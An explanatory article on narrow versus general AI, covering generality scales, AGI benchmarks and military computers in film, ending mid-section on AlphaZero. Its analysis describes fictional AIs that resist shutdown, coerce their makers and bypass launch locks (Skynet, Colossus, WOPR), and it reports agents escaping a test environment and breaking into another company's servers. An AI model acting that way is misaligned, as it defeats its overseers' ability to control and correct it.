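# Narrow and general AI in fiction and reality: why a single-purpose military system differs in risk from an AGI

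## What makes an AI system narrow or general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of machines for tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence. For most of the field's history, each AI system did one job, such as playing chess, reading postcodes on envelopes or steering a gun towards an incoming missile. These systems are called narrow AI. In the 2020s, general-purpose AI became common, in which a single model writes prose, answers medical questions, produces computer code and operates other software. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with the breadth and skill of a capable human being.

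The difference between narrow and general AI matters for safety, especially in weapons. In the films *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984), the military gives a computer one job, controlling nuclear forces, and the computer turns out to have something like a general mind. Real armed forces have relied on single-purpose automatic weapons for decades and have more recently begun to use general-purpose models. How much either kind of system resembles the computers in the films depends on what "general" means.

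### Definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is a review by more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines narrow AI as a system for only one specific task, such as chess, or a few very similar ones. General-purpose AI can do a variety of tasks. The report describes AGI as a "hypothetical" AI that would equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks.

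The terms "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" are easy to confuse. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explicitly warned against confusing them, because several existing systems already counted as general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition also distinguishes between them. An ordinary chatbot qualifies as general-purpose AI, but the standard for AGI is much higher.

The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because users can adapt models of this sort to related jobs such as designing small peptides. Many people would call it specialized. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classifies self-driving cars as narrow, although driving involves seeing, predicting what other road users will do and planning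 a route. Whether a system does one task or many depends partly on how finely the tasks are divided, so it makes more sense to treat generality as a matter of degree.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Everyday talk of "advanced" or "powerful" AI conflates three properties. Capability is how well a system does a given task, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the others.

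Capability affects how general a system appears, because counting the tasks it can do requires deciding how well it must do them. A stricter standard makes the same system look narrower. For example, a chatbot that translates into forty languages at the level of a holiday phrasebook is broad if basic phrases are enough, but useless if the translations must be good enough for legal contracts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on separate scales for generality and autonomy, and on two more for the complexity of a system's goals and its power to affect its surroundings. Above a null value for systems with no ability at all, their generality scale has five levels:

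- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot carry the skill over even to closely related tasks.
- G.2: it masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call for different mental abilities, for instance language and logic.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

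The autonomy scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as the people in charge dictate, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place real systems on both scales. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, gets G.1 for generality and A.3 for autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5, the chatbot of late 2022, gets G.3 and A.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gets G.3 and A.3 when it has tools such as control of a web browser. AlphaGo therefore matches Claude in autonomy but is much less general, while ChatGPT-3.5 matches Claude in generality but is less autonomous. A handful of profiles by two people is thin evidence for any particular grade, but it is enough to show that generality and autonomy can vary separately.

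The levels are verbal descriptions, and no test score marks the step from G.3 to G.4, which is the step in dispute for the strongest recent models. On the autonomy scale, a land mine fits both the second level, a system with a single automated task, and the top level, a system that acts without any control. Asking whether a person approves each step is simpler and gives a clearer answer in such cases.

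In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed how researchers use the word "agent" and found no standard definition. They quote two large developers: OpenAI's description emphasizes that agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The broadest of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect comes from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a land mine. A more useful definition, close to the one in Bengio and colleagues' glossary, limits the word to systems that pursue a goal by choosing a series of actions and observing the result of each.

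Five examples show how far the three properties can separate.

| System | Capability at its task | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Low: it responds to weight and cannot tell a soldier from a child | One reaction | High: after someone arms it, nobody approves the explosion |
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer | Very high: it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 | One game | Moderate: it chose its own moves, in games that people arranged |
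| Automatic ship-defence gun | High against fast incoming missiles | One task | High: in automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires without approval for each shot |
| Chatbot | Uneven: expert on some questions, wrong on some easy ones | Many tasks | Low: it answers and waits for the next message |
| Frontier agent, such as a coding agent | High on many tasks, still uneven | Many tasks | High: it can take a long series of steps between instructions |

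Ranking AI systems by how intelligent they seem gives the wrong order of danger. A mine has almost no capability or generality, yet it kills people. Deep Blue played chess better than any human alive but could harm nobody, because its moves changed only the position on a chessboard. A chatbot is far more general than an autonomous gun, but the gun fires without human approval.

Only the last row combines breadth with autonomy. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, one of Bengio and colleagues' examples of AI agents, can read files, write a program, run it, look at the error message and try again. They report that in late 2025 AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

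### A formula for generality

Is there a way to put a number on generality for any machine at all, without a list of tasks that humans happen to care about? The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned that phrase into mathematics:

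$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The agent can be a person, a program or anything else that receives information and acts.
- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will get. A game of chess is one such environment, with the reward for a win.
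- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

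An agent's score is the sum of its results in every possible environment, each multiplied by that environment's weight. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They illustrate the principle with an ordinary intelligence test question about which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58, but no examiner would accept that answer. An agent that does well by assuming simple patterns is doing what we normally call reasoning well.

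Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Its expected reward in the chess environment is close to the maximum, but chess takes a fairly large number of bits to describe, so that result carries very little weight. Deep Blue does poorly in all other environments because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter observe that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules were changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. They compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation, takes the best-looking action nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. That program could not play a decent game of chess, but it ranks above Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

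Suppose, for simplicity, that only three environments exist, with complexities of one, two and three bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that gets the full reward of 1 in the third environment and nothing in the other two scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. A generalist that gets half the reward in all three scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 0.4375. The generalist's score is 3.5 times as high, even though the specialist does better in the most complex environment.

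This result depends partly on which environment the specialist masters. A specialist in the simplest of the three would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. The formula therefore measures breadth but gives much more weight to simple tasks, which lowers a chess machine's score. If a game took just twenty bits to describe, mastering it would add about one millionth to the score.

Nobody can calculate the real measure for any agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the deeper obstacle is computing $K$, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. The obvious method is to try all programs in order of length, but some never finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A short program that is still running might eventually produce the right description or might run forever. Researchers can show that a program of a given length works,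 which puts an upper limit on $K$, but they have no general way to confirm that nothing shorter exists, so they can only approximate the measure.

The value of $K$ also depends a little on which idealised computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter show that changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But even a ten-bit shift changes a weight roughly a thousandfold.

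The formula captures the intuition that skill in one area, however great, is not generality. It has no term for autonomy or for effects on bystanders, so an automatic ship-defence gun would score about as low as Deep Blue.

### Scores for real systems

A practical measure has to start from a list of tasks, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take theirs from the study of human beings. By their definition, a system counts as AGI when its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. To make that testable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from over a century of test results. It gives them ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and a system with 100 per cent would count as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models, in points out of ten for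 each domain:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

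The zeros are more useful for judging generality than the totals most people quote. GPT-4 scored zero in four areas and GPT-5 in only one, so the newer model was broader as well as better. GPT-5's remaining zero was for storing new information over the long term, which humans do all day without noticing, while in mathematics it got full marks. The test is based on what a well-educated person commonly knows and can do, so full marks are not evidence of research-level skill. It also doesn't measure physical abilities or economic usefulness.

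A plain average of ten domain scores lets a high score in one domain make up for total failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) focuses on this weakness. A system that scores 100 in one domain and 0 in a second averages 50, the same as a system that scores 50 in both. Fourati argues that the first system is not halfway to general intelligence, because human abilities depend on one another and a missing one weakens the rest. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, gives the first system 0 and the second 50.

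Fourati's own measure runs through a whole family of means, from the ordinary average to ones that punish weak spots even more severely than the geometric mean, and averages the results. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 57 to 24 per cent. (Fourati prints GPT-5's ordinary average as 58.)

The criticism is fair, but the new numbers are less reliable than they look. A geometric mean is zero if any of the scores in it is zero. Fourati nevertheless reports 16 per cent for GPT-5 at that point, because the calculation replaces each zero with a very small positive number, and the choice of that number affects the final score. Penalising the missing memory makes sense if the score is meant to show whether a machine has a mind like ours. There is less reason to do so if the score is meant to show what damage a machine could do, because a model that forgets everything overnight can still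 write working attack code.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a different sense, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between individuals. Krakauer ran the same analysis on language models, using standard AI tests instead of IQ tests. On a set of four tests, the shared factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group includes the first "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign of specialisation.

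The earlier group has eight models and the later one has four, and Krakauer warns that samples of this size allow only provisional conclusions. If the drop is real, a good result on one test now predicts results on others less well. That would not mean that models had become narrower in the ordinary sense, because how strongly abilities correlate is different from how many abilities a model has. A population of models could have a strong common factor even if every one of them were mediocre.

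### Does AGI exist yet?

AI systems have quickly become much more general. According to Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to December 2025, leading general-purpose systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, write functional software from simple prompts and answer doctoral-level science questions as well as specialists do. Three years earlier, leading systems could do none of this reliably. The newer systems' abilities were still uneven, or "jagged", and they had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic mistake in a long task. Hendrycks and colleagues' table stops at GPT-5 and Krakauer's data at the end of 2025. Developers have released stronger models since, so those figures are probably too low for the best systems of 2026.

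Claims that AGI has arrived, or nearly arrived, are older than these results. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested GPT-4 on new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, and reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. Most people agreed on what GPT-4 had done and argued mainly about whether this amounted to general intelligence.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI depends on the definition, as Aguilera Briones (2026) shows in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. He tests a strong version of the claim, that these systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against rival definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supports the claim. A psychometric definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues does not, and neither does Google DeepMind's scheme,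 which rates depth and breadth separately and places frontier language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". An economic definition can't settle the matter without data on how much human labour AI has replaced. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, and he says that independent tests are still needed. His results are still plausible, because the definitions measure different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which studies predictions, similarly describes AGI as a family of related concepts and finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when it will arrive comes from people having different concepts in mind.

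People who deny that current systems are AGI give different reasons. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something new. He argues that benchmark scores show skill, which a system can gain from enough training data. *A Definition of AGI* sets out a scale on which GPT-5 fell well short. The 33 people who agreed on this scale include Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims made for language models, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio's international review still describes AGI as hypothetical.

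Chollet's objection is the hardest to answer with more results of the same kind, because any new score can be attributed to training. An objection based on a missing ability is easier to overturn. If a model acquires durable memory, its score in the table will no longer be zero, and anyone who relied on that zero will need a different argument.

The definition of AGI also has financial and legal consequences. Aguilera Briones notes that some contracts contain clauses that take effect when AGI arrives, and that the large laboratories each circulate a definition suited to their own plans, so the people with the most to gain from the decision often set the criteria. He limits this point to decisions that depend on the label itself. Research into a system's behavior and risks can proceed without the label.

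## What happens in the stories about military computers?

Scales for generality and autonomy apply to fictional machines as well as real ones. Four well-known stories put a computer in charge of nuclear weapons, and the computers range from a simple trigger to a superhuman mind. The least general is the Doomsday Machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). WOPR, in *WarGames*, plays games and has some unexpected other abilities. Colossus, from D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), and Skynet, from *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), both become AGI or something beyond it.

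| Machine | Assigned job | What it controls | What it can do by the end | What carries it from one task to many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Machine | Retaliate if anyone attacks the Soviet Union | Buried nuclear bombs | Only what it could do at the start | Nothing |
| WOPR | Simulate nuclear war and, if ordered, carry it out | Warning displays and the launch of US missiles | Talk, hunt for launch codes, apply a lesson from one game to another | Learning from games |
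| Colossus | Prevent war by controlling the nuclear weapons of the US and its allies | Those weapons, then Soviet ones too | Do original science, spy on people, govern the world | Linking with a Soviet computer |
| Skynet | Run US strategic defence | Nuclear missiles and bombers without crews | Fight a world war, design robots, send them back in time | Fast learning, then self-awareness |

### From a trigger to a mind

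In *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has buried bombs whose fallout would make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. Computers will set them off if a nuclear weapon strikes Soviet territory or if anyone tries to disarm them. The designers deliberately left out a human veto because an enemy might hope that a person would hesitate. But the threat can only deter people who know about it, and the Soviet leaders were saving the announcement for a party congress the following Monday. One bomber gets through, and the computers set off the buried bombs as designed.

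The Doomsday Machine is a land mine on the scale of a planet. It reacts to one kind of event in one way, it learns nothing, and nobody approves the explosion. (The Soviet Union later built a real system meant to make retaliation possible even after the death of its leaders.)

Colossus is more capable from the start. It sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, and the American president gives it control of the country's nuclear weapons because an unemotional machine seems safer than people. In its first message, Colossus announces that another system exists. This is Guardian, a similar Soviet computer that the CIA had failed to identify. Colossus therefore exceeds its makers' expectations even before it links with Guardian and becomes all-powerful. The two computers begin with elementary multiplication, move on to mathematics that no human can follow, and eventually merge.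 When the two governments cut the connection, each computer fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments give in.

By the end of the film, Colossus has its designer under constant surveillance, has ordered the execution of the programmers who tried to overload it, and is planning to displace half a million people to build a bigger computer on Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel). Its abilities and power have grown enormously, but its goal is much the same. Its makers wanted it to prevent war, and it does so by methods they would never have accepted.

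In the first *Terminator* film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that people trusted Skynet, a network of defence computers, to run everything and that it "got smart". In *Terminator 2*, the company behind Skynet first supplies computers that fly stealth bombers without crews, and they perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and becomes self-aware 25 days later. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

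In *Terminator 2*, Skynet learns "at a geometric rate", which means that something grows by a constant factor in each period, like money at compound interest. The film doesn't specify what is growing. A chess program could improve at a geometric rate for 25 days and still be able to do nothing but play chess. *Terminator 2* explains Skynet's new abilities, such as planning against people, by making it self-aware, which also gives it a new motive, survival. In principle, self-awareness, ability and motive could come separately. A system could plan well without any inner experience, and it could resist being switched off because it can't finish its job once it is off.

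The deadliest machine in these stories, the Doomsday Machine, has no intelligence at all. It leaves hope only for the few people who can shelter in deep mine shafts. Skynet's war kills three billion people, Colossus kills thousands in the film, and WOPR kills nobody.

All four machines control nuclear weapons and lack a working off switch. The Doomsday Machine explodes if anyone tampers with it, disconnecting WOPR would launch the missiles, and Colossus sits behind a radioactive moat. People designed all three this way. Only Skynet's operators still believe they can turn it off.

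### What would WOPR need general intelligence for?

*WarGames* is the most useful of these stories for separating narrow from general AI, because its military computer, WOPR, combines both. The film begins with a drill in which many US Air Force officers, believing that a Soviet attack is under way, refuse to turn the keys that launch their missiles. Engineers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, persuade the government to replace the officers with WOPR, which has spent years fighting simulated wars and learning from the results.

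David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games, connects to WOPR by telephone and guesses a password that its creator, Stephen Falken, left behind. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. The officers at NORAD see the simulated missiles on their screens and mistake them for real ones. David hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing because its one goal is to win.

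A narrow system could do all of this. Running a war simulation is a single task, and the false alarm requires only a connection between the simulator and the warning screens. The program doesn't need determination to continue after David hangs up, because it can keep running until someone stops it.

WOPR's failure to distinguish a game from a war is also typical of narrow AI. A game-playing program receives a description of the current position and produces a move. The description of a nuclear war game doesn't include whether the cities contain people. When David asks whether this is a game or real, WOPR asks what the difference is, and its inputs are indeed the same in both cases. Deep Blue would likewise have played the same chess if IBM had connected it to a giant board with heavy moving pieces and people standing on the squares.

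WOPR understands unexpected questions in ordinary English and gives relevant answers, which is much harder than offering a menu of games and accepting a choice. No computer could do that reliably in 1983, but modern general-purpose models can.

WOPR searches for the launch code by guessing, which takes no intelligence. On screen, it tries letters and digits at great speed and fixes them one at a time until it has all ten characters. Each character has 36 possibilities, so there are 36¹⁰ possible codes, or about 3.7 million billion. If the lock accepted only complete codes, a computer making a million guesses a second would need up to 116 years. If the lock confirms each correct character separately, as the film suggests, the computer needs at most 360 guesses.

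The hard part is deciding to look for the codes. In a simulated war, launching a missile is a legal move, and the game doesn't include the lock on the real missile. WOPR has to recognise that something outside the game is preventing it from winning, identify it and find a way round it. A narrow planning program could do this only if its designers had included the lock and the guessing procedure in its model of the world. Otherwise, WOPR would need a much wider understanding of its situation.

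At the end of the film, Falken and David make WOPR play tic-tac-toe against itself. A narrow system can easily do this. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, so a computer can check them all. It marks each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best available move, and finds that the game ends in a draw. A program can also learn the game by trial and error. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a learning machine out of 304 matchboxes filled with coloured beads, which improved as he added or removed beads after each game.

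WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds that none of them produces a winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". Running through the plans is its normal work, and a narrow simulator could list the results. Recognizing that tic-tac-toe has any bearing on nuclear war is much harder, because it requires applying a lesson from one game to another, whereas a chess program doesn't get better at poker by losing at chess. WOPR masters a whole family of games, which puts it on the second level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale, and its conversation suggests the third.

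WOPR could correctly predict the result of every plan and still launch the missiles. Suppose it scores a win as 1 and everything else as 0. If no plan produces a win, launching the missiles and leaving them in their silos both score 0, so WOPR has no reason to prefer peace. To stop the countdown, it must rate mutual destruction as worse than not playing, and it must treat refusal as an option even though the rules of the game may not list it. The happy ending therefore depends on WOPR's values, and the film never explains where they came from.

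By this point, an ordinary human precaution has already prevented one catastrophe. When the screens show a massive Soviet attack, Falken persuades the general in command to wait for confirmation, and staff at the bases that WOPR has listed as destroyed report that they are unharmed. The officers can find the computer's mistake without understanding the computer, as long as they have a source of information it doesn't control and enough time to use it.

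### Generals and the Terminator

In April 2017, General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, used one of these films to explain military policy on AI. He described narrow AI as teaching a machine to do a specific task. His example of general AI was the T-1000, the shape-shifting robot assassin in *Terminator 2*. According to C4ISRNET's *AI that can kill* (2017), he called general AI a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong". He said the armed forces were interested in narrow AI that would help people make decisions.

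Selva worried that someone might build narrow AI into a weapon that kills without human intervention. Such a weapon would need only a crude rule for choosing targets. He imagined an algorithm that targeted every grey-haired man with a flat-top haircut, a description of himself.

His contrast leaves out most of the AI in use today. A language model that can write software and summarise intelligence reports is far from narrow, but its usefulness doesn't depend on whether it is self-aware or has moral opinions. A system can also have very general abilities and a single, fixed goal. The T-1000 is an odd example of a machine that makes up its own mind about right and wrong, because it drives, lies and impersonates people to carry out one order, to kill a boy called John Connor.

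A year earlier, in 2016, Selva had used the same films for a different purpose. He described a "Terminator conundrum" about what would happen when a machine with AI could kill, and how people would know what was in its "mind." Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even bad ones. Selva treated the comparison as a reason for caution about delegating decisions to machines, while Work's question was about military competition and could easily serve as an argument for building faster weapons.

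### Do films change opinions about weapons?

People who want to ban autonomous weapons often call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea in a survey experiment, which they summarised in Good Authority, a website about political research. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the participants answered these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared the effect of the term "killer robots" with that of more neutral wording.

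The frightening term made no difference to people's opinions. Reminding them of the films had no significant effect across the whole sample either. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. When participants explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and they gave moral, philosophical and tactical objections.

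These results count against the claim that campaigners created public fear by using a clever name. Carpenter had already found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether people read its popular name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", or a plain description of its aims. She did think the name affected media coverage.

The experiment is less informative about small or slow effects. With about 500 people in each half, chance can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so a smaller effect of the reminder could go unnoticed. Young and Carpenter also couldn't randomly assign people to grow up watching science fiction, so fans may have disliked autonomous weapons for some other reason, such as a general interest in technology and its dangers.

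A reminder given during a survey also can't show how decades of such films have affected a whole society. The Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondering how the debate would look if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. This can't be tested, because there is no comparable country where the films never arrived.

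Other surveys suggest that fiction doesn't push opinion in one direction. In March 2020 the University of Delaware surveyed 1,900 American adults and found that 67 per cent of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch it. This result is compatible with Young and Carpenter's because the question concerned AI in general, and people who support developing AI can still object to armed robots.

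Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support for autonomous weapons increased when survey questions presented them as more necessary, according to Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Work's warning about competitors with Terminators also presents these weapons as necessary. If Horowitz's finding applies to that warning, describing a competitor's weapons as film robots could increase support for autonomous weapons.

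Most of this research is American, but *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23. It looked for four common stories, in which AI makes a country's weapons smarter, overthrows its makers, raises doubts about what it means to be human, or serves as a companion or guardian. People in all four countries recognised ideas from English-language popular culture, though India and Japan also had distinctive stories. Respondents felt uncertain and poorly informed about military AI, but they tended to view it negatively and mostly supported regulation. The study was not designed to establish whether the stories had caused these attitudes.

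The films contain more than one message about military robots, including a favorable one. Bode and colleagues point out that the older Terminator in *Terminator 2*, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, protects people, follows human orders and uses force with superhuman precision.

### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, news spread that OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internet users nicknamed 22 July "Skynet Day". In the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) compared the incident with *The Terminator* and with the scene in *Jurassic Park* in which the dinosaurs learn to open doors, but wrote that the Skynet of the films was not at hand. *Fortune* published the article under a headline about Cameron's warning, while WTOP News published the same text under a more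 cautious headline, *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026).

Kellman and Bahr mention an earlier use of the name Skynet. Israel's armed forces have used a system called Lavender, which scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, and a Reddit user responded to reports about it by saying that Skynet had arrived. The Israeli military says its analysts independently check the suggestions of such systems. Lavender has very little in common with the OpenAI agents, because it only produces a score on one question, while the agents could choose and carry out a long series of actions. Calling both Skynet hides this difference, which matters most for deciding what to fear from each.

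### Do the stories mislead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people treat films such as *The Terminator* as if they were past events to learn from. A screenwriter chooses what happens, and a story can be exciting without being likely. Few people believe the films are prophecies, but when a conversation starts from a film, everyone ends up discussing how far reality will differ from it, and possibilities no film has shown may never come up.

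Detailed stories also seem more probable than they are. In *Terminator 2*, a government hands its nuclear weapons to a computer, the computer develops general intelligence, its operators try and fail to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war in response. Suppose, for illustration, that each event has a one in two chance, given the ones before it. The chance of the whole sequence is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16, or about 6 per cent, and every extra detail lowers it further.

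This reasoning counts just as much against dismissing the danger because it sounds like a film. Even if one plot is unlikely, there may be many other ways for people to lose control of an AI system. A resemblance to Skynet isn't evidence for or against a prediction about a real machine.

Reynolds objects to the films for a more practical reason. Talk of Terminators draws attention to future superintelligent machines and away from software that already affects who lives and who dies. Armed forces use this software to process data, analyse intelligence and help select targets. He gives the example of Palantir, a defence technology company that said in 2023 that its software was informing targeting decisions in Ukraine.

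Heffernan (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons in Fiction and the Fiction of Autonomous Weapons*, thinks the comparison also hides who profits. Calling a weapon autonomous makes it sound as if it has its own will, when companies design it and governments buy and sell it. Heffernan adds that viewers who treat Cameron's films as forecasts miss their criticism of the arms industry and of people who behave like machines. *Dr. Strangelove* fits her reading especially well, because its machine works perfectly and the disaster comes from the people who built it, kept it secret and set it off.

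The evidence for these complaints is mainly examples. Reynolds shows that officials talk about Terminators, but doesn't show that they would pay more attention to targeting software if they stopped. A striking comparison might even get a dull subject into the news.

Cameron himself believes that the comparison is sound. In a 2024 video that Kellman and Bahr quote, he said, "The Skynet problem is an actual thing", and a year earlier he had called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger, because it leaves people unable to de-escalate. The best case for his view rests on the worry that people will give a machine power over something dangerous, that it will do something they never intended, and that they will be unable to stop it in time. This worry doesn't depend on time travel, metal skeletons, or a machine that is self-aware or hates anyone. Selva expressed much the same worry when he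 asked how people would know what was in a weapon's "mind".

Cameron is right about that central worry, but the comparison helps only with machines that could plausibly fail in that way. An agent that escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers raises the question of whether people can control it, even though it has no missiles and nobody has shown that it is conscious. With a system like Lavender, the likelier danger is that a busy officer accepts a wrong score, and anyone watching for a rebellion will miss it. A weapon that fires automatically at whatever matches its target description is much more like the Doomsday Machine than Skynet.

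## Can a single-purpose system become a general one?

Skynet becomes a general mind by learning fast, and Colossus by linking up with another computer. Real single-purpose systems can also learn fast, and some have gone from random to superhuman play in less than a day. But that training brought them no closer to doing a second job, because before it began their designers had fixed the range of things they could do.

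### What fixes a narrow system's range

Four things determine what a trained system can do: the information it receives, the outputs it can produce (its action space), the objective it is trained to achieve, and the data it learns from. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned a lot with little help. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games to study. After four hours of training, it outperformed Stockfish, a champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

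The only input to AlphaZero's chess network is a stack of 119 grids, each with 8 × 8 squares. Twelve grids show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repeated positions. The network gets these fourteen grids for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The remaining seven grids contain facts such as the move count and whether castling is still legal.

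Its output is just as restricted. The network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 encoded moves, one for every combination of 64 starting squares and 73 ways of moving. Of those 73 ways, 56 cover travelling up to seven squares in any of eight directions, 8 cover a knight's jumps, and 9 cover turning a pawn into something other than a queen. Most encoded moves are illegal in any given position (only 20 are legal at the start of a game), so the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero. The network also produces one number that estimates how the game will end.

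Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- $z$ is the actual result of a game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the result that the network predicted. If it predicted 0.4 and went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. A prediction of 0.9 would have brought it down to 0.01.
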